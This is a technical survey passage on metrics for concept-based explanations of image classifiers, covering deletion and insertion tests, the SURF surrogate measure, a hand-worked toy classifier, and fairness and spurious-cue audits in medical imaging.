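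Sobol indices don't show whether the set of concepts is adequate. They divide the variance that the masks produce, so they can look convincing even if the rebuilt activations are missing something important. In the 2023 study, Fel and colleagues compared rebuilt activations with the originals in the last layer of a ResNet50 and found a relative error of 0.57 for CRAFT's factorisation, where 0 would be a perfect match. Some of what is missing may be irrelevant to the class, but the indices can't show how much. They also don't show how large the effects are. Because the indices are divided by Var(*Y*), a network that barely reacts to any of the concepts can have the same indices as one that reacts strongly. A report should therefore include the variance itself and the completeness of the set.

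An average index for a class can also hide differences between images. Fel and colleagues suggest finding the most important concept in each image, then reporting how often each concept ranks first and how accurate the network is on those images. For the class "lemon", peel texture ranked first in 90% of the images. A pile of round yellow objects ranked first in some of the others, but the network classified only 40% of those correctly. The scores for individual images also helped explain mistakes. The network had labelled an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof because it was shaped like a lemon wedge.

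## Smallest sufficient and smallest destroying concepts

ConceptSHAP and Sobol indices give each concept a number, while the smallest sufficient concepts (SSC) and the smallest destroying concepts (SDC) are sets. The SSC are the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the network to predict "zebra", and the SDC are the smallest set whose removal stops it from making that prediction. Researchers rarely search for these sets and mostly use the two ideas to test whether another score ranks the concepts well.

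### From regions to concepts

Both ideas come from work on pixels. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, defined the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. For a photograph of seals, the classifier was over 90% confident when given only the sufficient region, which showed little more than part of one seal's face with its whiskers. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover all the evidence of seals in the picture.

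Dabkowski and Gal searched for such regions directly by training a second network to draw a small, smooth mask that keeps the class probability high when the classifier sees only the masked region and low when it sees only the rest. Ghorbani and colleagues adapted the two definitions to concepts to check the output of ACE, but they added or removed concepts in order of TCAV score instead of searching for the smallest set.

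### The test in ACE

ACE finds its concepts by clustering image segments, as the first section described. Ghorbani and colleagues cut each image into 15, 50 and 80 segments, padded them with grey and sorted them into 25 clusters. They kept the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster, and dropped clusters that were very small or came from only a few images. The test then has three steps:

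1. Calculate a TCAV score for each remaining cluster and rank the clusters by it.
2. Cut new images of the class in the same way, and assign each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembles.
3. For SSC, start with an empty image and add the concepts one at a time, from the highest rank down. For SDC, start with the full image and remove them in the same order, filling the gaps with grey. Record the accuracy after every step.

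The last step produces two curves, which later researchers call insertion and deletion curves.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the test on Inception-V3 with 1,000 validation images from 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The top five concepts alone brought accuracy to "within 80%" of the original, which presumably means at least 80% of it. Removing the same five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. The researchers also plotted the curves for random and reversed orders. A good ranking should change accuracy faster than a random one, and much faster than its own reverse.

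These results support the TCAV ranking as a whole, but they don't measure the effect of any single concept. One of the top five could contribute nothing. The curves also show the number of concepts, not the number of pixels they cover. If the top five concepts cover most of the photograph, removing them would make almost any network fail, so a random order is a fair comparison only if the random concepts cover about as much.

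### Patches on a blank background

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the concepts are enough without their usual arrangement. For each class, they placed examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, and made 100 such images. In 20 classes, including "zebra", the network classified more than 80% of them correctly. In more than half of the classes, it classified over 40% correctly. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. (The paper gives 0.001%, apparently a slip.)

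The players' jerseys were enough for the network to predict the basketball class, and they were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images inspected from that class, so the network had probably learned a shortcut that works well on ImageNet.

The test shows that the network can recognise many classes from scattered patches, but not that each patch is a small, simple concept. At the coarsest resolution an image has only 15 segments, so one patch may contain most of an animal.

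### Why a ranking can miss the smallest set

Choosing concepts in ranked order finds the smallest set only if the ranking suits that purpose. Suppose that in every zebra photograph, stripes add 3 to the zebra logit, the mane adds 2 and the dark muzzle adds 1.5. The network classifies a photograph as a zebra if the logit is at least 2.5. The photographs show so many stripes that a few more would not raise the logit, so the TCAV score for stripes is close to 0 and TCAV ranks stripes last.

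| Concepts, in TCAV order | Logit if the image shows only these | Logit if these are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mane | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Mane and muzzle | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Mane, muzzle and stripes | 6.5 | 0.0 |

According to the ranking, the network needs two concepts to predict "zebra", and all three must be removed to destroy the prediction. Both numbers are too high. Stripes alone give a logit of 3, which is sufficient, and removing just the stripes and the mane lowers the logit to 1.5, which destroys the prediction.

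Ranking the concepts by their contributions (3, 2 and 1.5) would have found both sets, consistent with the theorem of Fel and colleagues from the previous section. In a network with many classes, the contributions should be to the difference between the predicted class's logit and the rival's, because removing a concept can change the rival's logit too.

When concepts interact, there may be no single ranking that finds both the smallest sufficient set and the smallest destroying set. Suppose a network predicts "zebra" if it detects both stripes and a mane, or both hooves and a muzzle. Each of these pairs is a smallest sufficient set, but a smallest destroying set contains one concept from each pair, such as stripes and hooves. A ranking that starts with a sufficient pair can't also start with a destroying pair, so at least one of the curves will overstate the size of its smallest set.

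The alternative is to search for a set of concepts. With 25 concepts, testing every set of up to five takes 68,405 runs of the network per image, which is feasible for one photograph but not for thousands. A greedy search tests each remaining concept at every step and adds the best one to the set. It needs at most 325 runs, but it can miss concepts that only work together. *ReCBM* (2026) describes such a search for concept bottleneck models, which are built around concepts from the start. The search prioritizes concepts that influence the prediction and are hard to reconstruct from the others, so it is less likely to fill the set with near-duplicates. The reported accuracy is averaged over only the classes for which the search found a sufficient set, so readers also need to know how many classes that was.

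### What fills the gap

Removing a concept from an image leaves a hole that must be filled, and the filling, or imputation, can add evidence of its own. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a classifier that may take a green patch for grass and raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". They also showed that a mask can change a prediction through alterations that people barely notice. In their example, the network no longer recognised a tabby cat that looked almost unchanged.

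Alternatives to a fixed colour also have weaknesses. Dabkowski and Gal say that blurring leaves too much evidence in smooth scenes such as seashores and mountains. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared filling each segment with its own average colour against using six fixed colours and random colours, and found that the average colour hid the least from the network. It hid even less when the images were cut into smaller segments, because a small segment is often nearly uniform, so its average colour looks much like the original.

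Inpainting algorithms, which fill a gap by extending its surroundings, produce more natural images. But Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, warn that inpainting can restore what the analyst wanted to hide. If an algorithm fills a hole in a zebra's flank with more stripes, the prediction will stay the same, and stripes will look unimportant.

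Grobrügge and colleagues instead use an existing technique that applies the mask inside the network, carrying it through the layers and discarding values that depend only on hidden pixels. The outline of the mask can still reveal information. If the image shows only the savannah behind a zebra, for example, the hidden region is shaped like a zebra. They therefore shrink any visible region that covers more than a quarter of the image, so that its edge no longer traces the animal.

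Cropping avoids filling altogether. Dabkowski and Gal cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the important region, enlarge it to the network's input size and score it as:

*s* = log(max(*a*, 0.05)) − log(*p*)

Here *a* is the crop's share of the image and *p* is the class probability for the crop. Lower scores are better. A crop that covers 20% of the image and keeps a probability of 0.9 scores −1.50, while the full image with the same probability scores 0.11. Cropping works for a compact concept such as a face, but a rectangle around scattered patches of grass would contain most of the photograph.

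Unnatural images weaken some results more than others. If a network picks the right class out of 1,000 from a few patches on a blank background, the strangeness of the image is unlikely to explain its success, though it may explain a failure. In SDC, the strangeness may also explain why a prediction changes when a concept is removed, so a prediction that survives the removal is more informative. By this reasoning, ACE's results for stitched images are stronger evidence than its deletion curve, except where the filling or the outline points to the correct class.

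### Overlaps, duplicates and wrong labels

Even if the removed pixels are filled in perfectly, removing one concept can remove others with it. ACE segments each image at three resolutions, so every pixel belongs to three segments and possibly to three concepts. Removing "torso" also removes the stripes on it, so the effect shown for the torso on the curve includes the effect of the stripes.

Duplicate concepts cause the opposite problem. For one class, ACE treated wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores. If an image contains both wavy and shiny water, removing only the wavy part may not change the prediction. The count also becomes hard to interpret, because a "top five" that includes three kinds of ocean contains only three distinct ideas.

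The second step of the test assigns every segment of a new image to some concept, even if it resembles none of them closely. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) examined ACE's concepts for police vans. The concepts looked much more coherent on the training images than on new ones, where each concept appeared in only some of the images and was hard to identify. When this happens, removing "police logo" may remove a patch of sky instead, so a flat curve is little evidence about whether logos affect the predictions.

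Better segmentation helps only with concepts that have a clear outline. *HU-MCD*, Grobrügge and colleagues' method, uses the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects. *ConceptScope* (2025) points out that HU-MCD typically finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes. Segmentation can't separate a subtype such as "military" from the aircraft itself.

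Li and colleagues also object that SSC and SDC capture only some of the properties that matter in a concept. A set can be small and sufficient even though people can't tell what its members represent.

### Inpainted images in SSCCD and MCD

Vielhaben and colleagues used SDC to compare ways of finding concepts. In one of these, SSCCD, a concept is a subspace with several dimensions instead of a single direction, so one concept can cover basketball shirts of many colours. They tested a ResNet50 on ten ImageNet classes, removing the concepts one by one and filling the gaps by inpainting. They plotted accuracy against the share of hidden pixels, which keeps a method from scoring better just because its concepts are larger. Accuracy fell more sharply with SSCCD than with ACE or with concepts from principal component analysis.

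They left out SSC on purpose. An SSC test begins with almost everything hidden, so inpainting has to generate most of the picture, and they did not consider their inpainting good enough for this.

The comparison with ACE varies both the concepts and how they are ranked. SSCCD ranked the concepts separately for each image, using a relevance score that itself relied on removing and inpainting regions, while ACE used one TCAV ranking for the whole class. SSCCD's ranking therefore had the advantage of matching both the image and the test. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that such a benchmark should change either the concepts or the ranking, but not both.

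A year later, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) returned to the SDC test in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*. They again avoided SSC and used inpainting, but this time with a better-trained ResNet50 and concepts from its last hidden layer. They noticed that a method can score well on SDC trivially. If one "concept" covers the entire dog in an image, removing it destroys the prediction in a single step, but the explanation shows only that the dog matters.

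With two of the five methods, accuracy fell when the researchers removed the first concept and then stayed level. Both methods force the concepts to be at right angles to each other, which seems to prevent them from separating related parts such as a dog's head and its fur. Among the other three, the main version of MCD produced a steeper decline than a simpler clustering method and ACE.

A steep curve is therefore good only up to a point, and the curve alone doesn't show where that point is, so the researchers had to look at the concepts too. They also counted how many concepts each method needs to cover half of the class's weights in the final layer, which measures conciseness without deleting anything. MCD needed 4.8 concepts on average, and principal component analysis needed 146.7.

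### Deleting concepts inside the network

Many researchers now remove concepts from the activations or the weights, which avoids leaving holes in the image. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) uses two versions of SDC. One hides the image regions where a concept is strongly active. The other zeroes the layer's weights most closely tied to the concept, which also affects any other concept that depends on them.

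*FACE* (2025) reports insertion and deletion scores for three methods of finding concepts: ICE, CRAFT and the paper's own method, FACE. ICE and CRAFT both factorise activations into concept vectors. The scores are averaged over five runs on ImageNet, and higher is better for both.

| Method | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, ResNet-34 | Insertion, MobileNetV2 | Deletion, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
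| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.916 | 0.346 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.886 | 0.646 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.974 | 0.882 |

The insertion scores are all close together, while the deletion scores differ by a factor of up to 2.5. On MobileNetV2, ICE beats CRAFT at insertion but does much worse at deletion. A few of ICE's concepts seem to be enough for the prediction, but the network can often make the same prediction without them. Reporting only one of the two curves would hide this difference.

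Other recent tests improve on the comparison. *FaCT* (2025) introduces a network whose logits split exactly into contributions from its concepts. Its test deletes the same concepts from the same layer in different orders, so only the ranking varies, as Vielhaben and colleagues had asked. Accuracy dropped faster when concepts were ranked by their exact contributions than by previous importance scores, especially in earlier layers. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares keeping or removing the top few concepts with doing the same to random concepts, drawn only from those that contribute positively to the prediction. This baseline is harder to beat than a random choice among all concepts, most of which may be irrelevant to the image.

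*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) moves the activations in gradual steps along a concept's direction to insert it, and in the opposite direction to delete it, instead of removing the concept outright. It records the class's margin over other classes rather than the class's raw logit. On 1,000 ImageNet images, some of the competing methods had negative insertion scores, meaning that inserting their "important" concepts lowered the network's confidence in the class they were supposed to explain.

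### The case against deletion tests

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) argues that researchers should give up deletion tests for this purpose, for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and setting pixels, weights or concept strengths to zero does not guarantee this. Second, deletion may produce images or activations unlike any the network normally encounters, and a highly non-linear network can behave unpredictably on them. Earlier researchers even built models whose behaviour on such inputs hid their reliance on undesirable features.

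Their alternative is to check whether someone could work out the network's outputs from the explanation. This requires a surrogate, a formula that turns the concepts back into outputs. ConceptSHAP's completeness test also uses one. Kumar and Ahuja criticise such surrogates for being too complex. If a small neural network turns the concepts into a prediction, a person who sees only the concepts can't follow how it does so. They add that the existing surrogates ignore the importance scores and measure errors on only one class.

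Their own measure is called surrogate faithfulness, or SURF. For each class, it multiplies the strength of every concept in the image by the concept's importance and adds up the results:

predicted logit of class *i* = Σ (importance of concept *k* for class *i*) × (strength of concept *k*)

For example, if stripes have a strength of 2 and an importance of 1.5, and the mane has a strength and importance of 1, the predicted zebra logit is 4. SURF has two error scores. The first is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual logits over all classes. The second converts both sets of logits to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives a number between 0 and 1. If the network's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate's are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2.

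### Testing the measures against each other

Faithfulness has no known correct value, so Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose faithfulness ranking they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 100 kinds of objects. The first explanation is perfect. It gives each class one concept, whose direction and importance come from that class's weights in the final layer. The second keeps these directions but has random importances, and the third has random directions and importances. A good measure should give no error for the first, a large error for the third, and an error in between for the second. The table shows the errors in the probabilities, averaged over ten repetitions.

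| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's, trained on class probabilities | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP's, trained on logits | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| ICE's | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

With random directions (first row), ConceptSHAP's surrogate picked the same class as the network for 97.6% of the images, compared with 9.0% for the perfect explanation. This confirms the concern from the previous section that a powerful map can extract a lot of information from meaningless directions.

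The poor results for the perfect explanation are harder to interpret. A map that reproduces the outputs almost certainly exists in this case, because the layer has 2,048 activations and only 100 classes depend on them. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* gives a starting learning rate of 0.1, which is high for this kind of map, so training may have failed.

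ICE's surrogate gives the second explanation a perfect score because it doesn't use the importances. This is a flaw if the surrogate is meant to measure the whole explanation, but not if it is meant to measure only the concepts. SURF's perfect score in the first column follows from its definition, since its formula has the same form as the network's final layer. The test therefore shows that SURF does what its designers intended, but it isn't independent evidence that SURF is the right measure.

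With random importances, SURF's surrogate still picked the network's top class for 97.5% of the images, even though its probabilities were badly wrong. ACE's SSC and SDC curves record only accuracy, so they could miss such errors. Recording the logit margin or the probability at every step would make the curves more sensitive.

### How the concept methods scored

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods of finding concepts, with five concepts per class, on the same object-recognition task. The methods include CDISCO, which uses singular value decomposition, and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions.

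| Method | Error in probabilities | Error in logits | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |

The completely random explanation had an error of 0.883, so by this measure CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did no better than chance. Adding concepts steadily improved the results for MCD and HU-MCD until the gains levelled off, but improved them little or not at all for CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE.

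Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. For some methods, this depends partly on what one expects from an explanation. CRAFT learns its zebra concepts from images that the network labels "zebra", while SURF also requires them to predict the zebra logit of a photograph of a car, which Kumar and Ahuja give as one reason for the large errors. In addition, CRAFT's importance scores are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. In the previous section's example, the indices of stripes and the mane were 0.36 and 0.64. Used as weights without rescaling, they would predict a logit of 1 instead of 7. The benchmark shows that one can't add up CRAFT's scores to get the network's output, but it doesn't show that CRAFT identifies the wrong concepts for zebras.

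### What speaks for deletion tests

Kumar and Ahuja considered deletion tests unreliable and left them out of their experiments, so they have no measurements to support their case against them. Deletion tests and SURF agree in part where they can be compared. HU-MCD did better than MCD in the deletion-based tests of Grobrügge and colleagues and also on SURF, though only with a small number of concepts. But CRAFT did better than ICE on the deletion scores in *FACE*, while ICE did better on SURF's error in probabilities. The networks and datasets were different, so it isn't clear which approach is wrong.

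SURF works only at the last layer, because it requires that only a linear step follow. The objection about unfamiliar activations is weakest there, since deleting a concept from the activations lowers the logit by exactly the concept's contribution, however unusual the remaining activations are. The objection is much stronger for deletions in images or earlier layers, but SURF can't replace the deletion test there. A deletion test also measures the network's own output, whereas a surrogate tests how well a formula describes the network.

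*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced the synthetic birds later used in the work on pattern CAVs. Because a program draws each bird, it can redraw the same bird without its beak, leaving no hole to fill. Comparing the network's outputs for the two images shows how much the beak matters. An analyst can check a deletion test on such images before applying it to photographs, though a test that works on cartoon birds may not work on real ones.

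For photographs, the choice of filling remains the main weakness. In 2022, Vielhaben and colleagues thought that it strongly affected the numbers but usually not which method came first. But in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, the same three researchers (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) report that pixel-based versions of the test can rank explanation methods in contradictory ways, depending on how the analyst fills the gaps and whether the analyst removes the most or the least important features first.

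An analyst can guard against this by running the test with several fillings, such as grey, blur and inpainting, and by hiding the concepts in both orders, most important first and least important first. If hiding 20% of the pixels damages the image regardless of what they show, accuracy will fall in both orders, and the gap between the two curves will stay small. If accuracy falls to 30% when the most important concepts are hidden first but only to 85% when the least important are hidden first, the damage alone can't explain the difference. If the gap is large with all the fillings, the ranking probably reflects something the network uses.

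## One small classifier scored by every metric, and how to choose

Researchers have mostly tested these metrics on different networks, so when two scores disagree, it is hard to tell whether the metric or the network is the cause. To avoid this problem, this section applies every metric to one made-up classifier that is small enough to work out by hand.

### A classifier that needs A or B

Suppose a layer has three activations, *a*, *b* and *c*. Each is 1 if the input has concept A, B or C, and 0 if it doesn't. A could stand for stripes, B for a mane and C for dry grass. The output for class 1, "zebra", is:

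*h* = *a* + *b* − *ab*

The output is 1 if the input has A, B or both, and 0 if it has neither. C doesn't appear in the formula, so the classifier ignores it. But C is much more common in class 1:

| Inputs | Share of the data | Share of these with C |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, with A and B | 40% | 90% |
| Class 1, with only A | 5% | 90% |
| Class 1, with only B | 5% | 90% |
| Class 0, with neither | 50% | 10% |

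The classifier gets every input right. These are its scores:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV for class 1, exact concept directions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| TCAV for class 1, mean-difference CAVs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ConExp | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| CaCE, all inputs | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| CaCE, class 1 only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.267 |
| Accuracy on class 1 without this concept | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
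| Accuracy on class 1 with only this concept | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index, input with A and B | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0 |

Depending on the row, C is irrelevant, nearly as important as A, or exactly as important. Four effects explain the disagreements.

### Saturation

The derivative of the output with respect to *a* is 1 − *b*, which is zero whenever the input has B. In class 1, 90% of the inputs have B, so only the 10% with A alone have a positive sensitivity to A, and the TCAV score is 0.1. On the usual scale, where 0.5 is neutral, this score would mean that A counts strongly against the class, even though no derivative is negative.

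A significance test against random directions would miss A. Among inputs with only A or only B, a random direction has a positive sensitivity for about half. Its sensitivity is zero for all other inputs, so its average score is also 0.1. If zero sensitivities count as one half, as in the smooth score of Schnoor and colleagues, A can score up to 0.55 and C scores 0.5. A then correctly ranks above C, but by at most 0.05.

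CaCE shows a larger effect because it switches the concept fully on and off. The output is always 1 with A on and equals *b* with A off. Since *b* averages 0.45, the effect is 0.55. Within class 1, however, the effect is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.10, because B usually keeps the output at 1 when A is off. Most of the 0.55 comes from adding A to inputs that had neither concept. The average over all inputs is therefore the one needed for finding out what could make the classifier predict "zebra", and the average over class 1 is the one needed for explaining its predictions on existing zebra photographs.

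### Confounding

The 0.1 for A depends on knowing the exact direction of the concept, but in practice the analyst gets the direction from examples. Among inputs with A, 89% have B and 90% have C. Among inputs without A, 9% have B and 17% have C. The difference in mean activations between inputs with and without A is therefore (1, 0.80, 0.73). For C, the difference is (0.72, 0.72, 1).

All three CAVs now point partly towards both A and B. Every input with only A or only B has a positive sensitivity to all three, so each concept scores 0.2. That score is twice the average for random directions and would recur in every run with enough examples, so C would pass a significance test against random CAVs.

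Nicolson and colleagues found the same effect in a trained network. In one version of their synthetic dataset, triangles were the only red shapes. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably didn't use colour, yet "red" had a high TCAV score. When they trained a network on data in which every colour appeared equally often with every shape, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers.

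*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes one remedy for CAVs that represent a confounder, which is to take all the examples from one class. Within class 1, C is independent of A and B, so its mean difference is (0, 0, 1). The mean difference for A becomes (1, −0.11, 0). The TCAV scores return to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.

With a limited number of examples, the first two numbers in C's direction would be slightly above or below zero by chance. Their signs alone would decide the score, which would vary between 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and average about 0.1, the same as for A. This is an extreme case of the instability that Wenkmann and Garreau attribute to inputs with zero sensitivity. Reporting the size of the sensitivities would distinguish C from A, because C's would be close to zero.

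### Prediction without use

ConExp gives C a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80, because 90% of the inputs with C belong to class 1 and 10% of those without it do. The score accurately measures association, and knowing C would help someone guess the classifier's answer. But changing C would never change that answer, so its CaCE is 0.

ConceptSHAP also gives credit for this kind of usefulness. With chance at 0.5, C alone has completeness 0.8, and A and B each have 0.9. A and B together reach 1, while adding C to either of them leaves completeness at 0.9. C comes first in a third of the possible orders, where it adds 0.8, and it adds nothing in the other orders, so its share is 0.8/3 = 0.267. A adds 0.9 when it comes first and 0.1 otherwise, which gives 0.367.

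A regression on all three concepts reduces the credit for C but may not remove it. A linear regression of the output on *a*, *b* and *c* gives coefficients of 0.44 each for A and B and 0.17 for C. C still gets some credit because a sum of separate effects can't reproduce the rule "A or B", and including C reduces the remaining error. Adding the product *ab* to the regression lowers the coefficient for C to 0, but the analyst has to know or guess how the concepts interact.

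### Redundancy

Removing A lowers the accuracy on class 1 only to 0.9, because B is usually present too. Removing both lowers the accuracy to 0. As in the first section's zebra example, one concept is sufficient but the smallest destroying set contains two. An analyst who removes concepts one at a time might conclude that neither matters much.

The Sobol index avoids this by weakening several concepts at once. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the random strengths of A and B, the output for an input with both is 1 − (1 − *M*₁)(1 − *M*₂). Its variance is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. The variance when only *M*₁ varies, averaged over *M*₂, is 1/3 × 1/12 = 4/144, so the total index of A is 4/7. The first-order index, which leaves out interactions, is 3/7. For an input with only A, both indices of A are 1.

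CaCE, deletion and the Sobol index all correctly give C no effect, but only because every change in this example is exact.

### Choosing a metric

An analyst can use these differences to choose metrics in six steps.

To choose a metric, it helps to ask a question that specifies the change, the output and the inputs, such as "How much would adding a ruler to photographs of harmless moles raise the melanoma logit?" "Is this concept important?" is too vague, since the answer for C depends on what "important" means.

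**The choice of metric also depends on the available data and access.** In their survey, Poeta and colleagues narrow the choice of method with up to three questions about whether the user can change the model, whether concept labels exist and, depending on the answers, what kind of explanation the user wants. For a trained model, the choice also depends on whether the analyst can edit inputs and see activations. An analyst with only concept labels and predictions can compute ConExp, but should treat the result as a list of concepts that might affect the predictions.

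**Pick a metric that answers the question.**

**It helps to add a second metric with different weaknesses.** ConExp and TCAV with mean-difference CAVs both make C look important, but their agreement is weak evidence that C matters because both rely on the same correlations. The table shows some better pairs.

| Question | First metric | Second metric | What the second can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
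| Does the output change when the concept changes? | CaCE | Removing the concept's direction from the activations | Side effects of the image editor |
| Does the network respond to a direction in a layer? | TCAV, with the size of each sensitivity | Larger steps along the direction | Saturation |
| Does a list of concepts cover what the network relies on? | Completeness and ConceptSHAP | Deleting each concept from the full set | Credit for concepts the network ignores |
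| Which few concepts are enough? | Smallest sufficient concepts | Smallest destroying concepts | Redundancy |

**Analysts should run a positive and a null control.** A positive control is a network known to depend on a particular concept. Rahman and colleagues used two matched groups of skin images for theirs. The groups differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target concept and by no more than 0.158 in any other. But when a second model labelled the same images, the groups differed by up to 0.90 in some of the other concepts. Analysts should therefore check the balance with labels they did not use for the matching.

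Matching can also make a control too easy for methods that handle correlated concepts poorly, as it did for Rahman and colleagues' regression. A harder control would include a concept like C, which is correlated with the class but which the network does not use.

A null control is a network trained on shuffled labels. For each network, Rahman and colleagues subtracted the largest effect of any other concept from the target concept's effect, then divided the result by the standard deviation of the logits. For three of the four concepts, this margin was higher in 23 of 24 positive controls than in any of the 18 null controls. For the fourth, regression structures, it was close to zero even in the positive controls. A rule based mainly on which effect was largest would have accepted five null controls as positive controls.

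The number of null networks limits how small the p-value can be. If a real network's score is higher than those of all 18 null networks, the p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053, the smallest possible with 18. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 null networks.

Each score needs a confidence interval that accounts for whatever could have turned out differently, such as the choice of concept examples, and also the training seed if the claim is about more than one network. A claim that a concept has no effect needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant result may only mean that there was too little data. The analyst decides in advance the largest effect that would count as negligible, in either direction, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within those limits. If the limits are −0.05 and 0.05, a CaCE interval from −0.01 to 0.02 supports "no meaningful effect", but one from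 −0.10 to 0.14 doesn't, though it also includes zero.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) applied such a test to chest X-ray models. The study tested whether patients whose sex, race or age is easier to read from a model's embeddings are also easier to identify as part of its training data. A correlation counted as zero only if its 95% interval lay between −0.1 and 0.1 and the demographic information explained less than 1% of additional variance. All 72 associations in one of the two datasets met both conditions.

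### Auditing for a protected attribute

A chest X-ray classifier may not use patients' race or sex even if its features can predict them. A common way to check is to freeze the network, replace its last layer and train the new layer to predict the attribute, but the original last layer may ignore features that the new one uses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) show this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They compare the procedure to a diagnostic test that detects every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

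CaCE is the metric to use for testing whether the classifier uses the attribute, but it requires images that differ only in that attribute, which are hard to make. Jung, Yu and colleagues (*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, 2026) used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in photographs and had five annotators check every pair. Only 230 of 720 pairs from one collection and 144 of 632 from another were good enough.

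Jung and colleagues then measured how often the edit changed a network's answer about whether a person had blond hair. The answer changed in 10.3% of the pairs for an ordinary network and in 2.5% for one trained to give the same answer to both versions. But the second network treated the sexes less equally. Among images with the same true label, the largest difference between the sexes in how often the network gave a particular answer was 47.1 percentage points for the ordinary network and 51.0 for the second.

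The two results are compatible. Hair length, for example, is correlated with sex, but editing someone's beard and jawline doesn't change it. A network that relies on hair length can therefore have a CaCE for sex near zero and still make more mistakes for one group. An audit should report error rates for each group alongside the causal effect.

The error rates also need careful interpretation, because groups can differ in age and in how common a disease is. In one of the datasets that Glocker and colleagues used, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than Asian and White patients. When the researchers resampled the test images to balance such differences, some of the performance gaps disappeared.

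Where editing is impossible, an analyst can erase the attribute from the activations. Askari and Golnari removed everything that a linear classifier could use to read sex, race and age from the embeddings, then trained new classifiers on the result. These classifiers differed less between age groups in how often they called sick patients healthy. Because the classifiers were retrained, this finding describes what such classifiers tend to learn, not what a particular existing classifier used.

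Retraining on balanced data has the same limitation but can still confirm a suspicion. Rane and colleagues' network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy (chance was 50%). Their variance method attributed the final output mainly to sex. When they trained a new network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The subsample was also smaller, which may explain part of the drop, so a fairer comparison would use an unbalanced subsample of the same size.

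### Finding a spurious cue in medical images

Dermatologists often photograph moles next to a ruler or draw on the skin around them. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which such markings reduced a certified network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it recognised as harmless, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

TCAV can be inconclusive because its results can differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether the presence of a ruler influenced their melanoma classifier. TCAV suggested at one layer that a ruler made a melanoma prediction more likely, and at another that it made one less likely. The accuracy of the CAVs differed by less than one percentage point between the two layers, so there was no good reason to trust one layer over the other.

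A ruler is much easier to edit in a photograph than a person's sex, so an analyst can paste one into photographs without a ruler and measure the change in the melanoma logit. The analyst needs separate averages for harmless and cancerous lesions, because another cue may not change the logit when the network already assigns melanoma a high probability. Pasting a plain strip of the same size in the same place shows how much of the change comes from covering part of the skin. The analyst can use TCAV as the second metric, with CAVs trained within one class.

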